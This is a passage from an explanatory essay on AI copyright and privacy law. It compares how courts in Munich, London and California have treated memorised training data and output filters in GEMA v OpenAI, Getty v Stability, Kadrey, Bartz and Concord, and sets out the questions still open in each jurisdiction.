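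The court's order is the most important part of the ruling for filtering. According to the text published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's official legal database, the court prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in language models, as it had done in models 4 and 4o. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. A filter that caught every line of the lyrics would prevent infringing answers but would leave the copies in the models. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court recognised that training data is hard to remove from a finished model but still expected OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction* reports that the court refused OpenAI's request for time to adapt.

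OpenAI may be able to comply with the Munich court's order without unlearning anything. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could buy a licence, or it could perhaps run the models on servers abroad, which would end the storage in Germany, and filter the answers that German users receive.

Output filters can also make infringement harder to prove. GEMA could show that the models contained the lyrics only because ChatGPT repeated them. If OpenAI had blocked the lyrics from the start, the copies would still have been unlawful on the court's reasoning, but GEMA would have had much more difficulty finding them. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* points out that rights holders will have to prove specific prompts to enforce the judgment, and a good filter would make those prompts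 harder to find too.

### The High Court in London finds none

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the generated pictures, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by distributing the model there.

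On 4 November 2025, the High Court decided that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. English law treats electronic storage in any medium as copying, and the judge accepted that this includes intangible media such as cloud storage. But she wrote that "an infringing copy must be a copy", in a passage quoted by Taylor Wessing. An earlier case had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held the copied material. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of the photographs, so they had never been an infringing copy, even though the training had involved copying elsewhere.

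The judge relied partly on the size of the weights. They took up 3.44 gigabytes and the training collection about 220 terabytes, a ratio of roughly one to 64,000, so the weights could not contain every picture. This is a good argument against wholesale storage but a weak one against the storage of particular works, since the lyrics of nine songs would fit into a few tens of kilobytes. The judge also accepted that a model can memorise images that appear many times in its training data, such as watermarks, but Getty had neither alleged nor proved that this had happened to any of its copyright works.

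Taylor Wessing therefore attributes the different outcomes mainly to the evidence. GEMA could show the court nearly exact lyrics, while Getty had no comparable pictures. That explanation is persuasive, since the English judgment does not rule out a claim by someone who can prove that a model has memorised a particular photograph. However, an English court might not accept the Munich court's test, under which a model contains a work if the work can be reproduced from it.

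### Filters in American copyright cases

American courts have given more weight to what users receive. To decide whether copying a work without permission is fair use, a court weighs several factors, including the effect on the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, a federal court in California considered how much of the plaintiffs' books Meta's Llama models would repeat. Meta had trained the models not to reproduce memorised text, and an expert using prompts designed to extract it never got more than fifty words and punctuation marks from any of them. The judge used this evidence to assess market harm, as Taylor Wessing explains, and did not consider whether the weights were copies. The plaintiffs lost largely because they had not proved that Meta's copying harmed their sales.

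In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week, another California judge noted that Anthropic had put software between its model and its users to stop infringing text from reaching them. He found that the training was fair use but did not excuse the company's use of pirated books to build a library.

The Munich court later applied the same American doctrine and reached the opposite conclusion. On 31 July 2026, it ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an American company whose model had generated music closely resembling six well-known songs. According to the court's press release, published by DATEV, the judges again found copies in the model. They also decided that the training in the United States was not fair use. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because little or none of the training data had reached users in those cases. An effective filter could therefore have helped Suno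 defend its training in the United States, even though the same court would have disregarded it when deciding whether the model contained copies in Germany.

The parties to an ongoing case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, have also used filtering to settle part of their dispute. Music publishers complained that Anthropic's Claude models reproduced song lyrics, and they asked a California court for an order covering both outputs and training while the case continued. In January 2025, the court approved an agreement on outputs. Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to future models. If the publishers found the guardrails were failing, they could notify Anthropic, which would have to investigate and respond.

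The agreement gave the publishers a promise about answers fairly quickly, but left the dispute over training unresolved. In March 2025, the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics before trial, because the publishers had not shown that the training would cause them irreparable harm.

### Preventing harm and removing the copy

The best argument for filtering is that people are usually harmed by what others read. Strangers who see the false story may think Holmen is a murderer, and the woman loses her privacy when someone learns from the chatbot where she was born. A songwriter loses income when people read the lyrics without paying for a licence. A filter can reduce all these harms sooner than retraining the model can.

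A songwriter, though, may be wronged by the unauthorised copying itself. GEMA wants to charge AI companies for training as well as for outputs, and filtering outputs does not cancel any debt for past copying. The woman would have to rely on the filter for as long as the company keeps the model, and she would have no practical way to check that the filter still works.

These arguments are stronger under some laws than others. An output filter addresses most of the harm in Holmen's complaint about a false statement, although noyb also wants the model changed. If someone objects to a company holding a record at all, filtering doesn't remove the record. The GDPR protects both interests, so a regulator could reasonably demand a filter immediately and still require changes to the model's weights later.

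### What is settled in each jurisdiction

No court of final appeal has decided any of these questions. The table shows how far each jurisdiction had got by early October 2026.

| Jurisdiction and law | Decided so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| EU, personal data | Authorities' common position is that a model can itself hold personal data | Whether blocking can satisfy a valid request for erasure or correction |
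| Germany, copyright | A regional court has twice treated memorised works in a model as copies | Whether higher courts agree |
| England, copyright | Weights that have never stored a work are not an infringing copy | Whether proof of memorisation would change the result |
| United States, copyright | Trial judges have counted limited output in favour of fair use | Whether memorised text makes the weights a copy |

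OpenAI has appealed against the Munich ruling. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), it argues that the judges misunderstood how models work and that models hold no copies of training data that anyone could simply call up. The appeal was undecided at the end of July 2026, according to dpa's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*, and the Suno judgment was not final either. In England, the judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

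The EU's Court of Justice could settle the German question for all member states. The Munich judges declined to refer the case there, although Hogan Lovells notes that both GEMA and OpenAI had suggested it. Related questions about AI and copyright are already before the Court of Justice in a Hungarian case, C-250/25, and the Munich appeal court could still refer its own. The answer would not bind English courts, so running the same filtered model could be lawful in London but unlawful in Munich.
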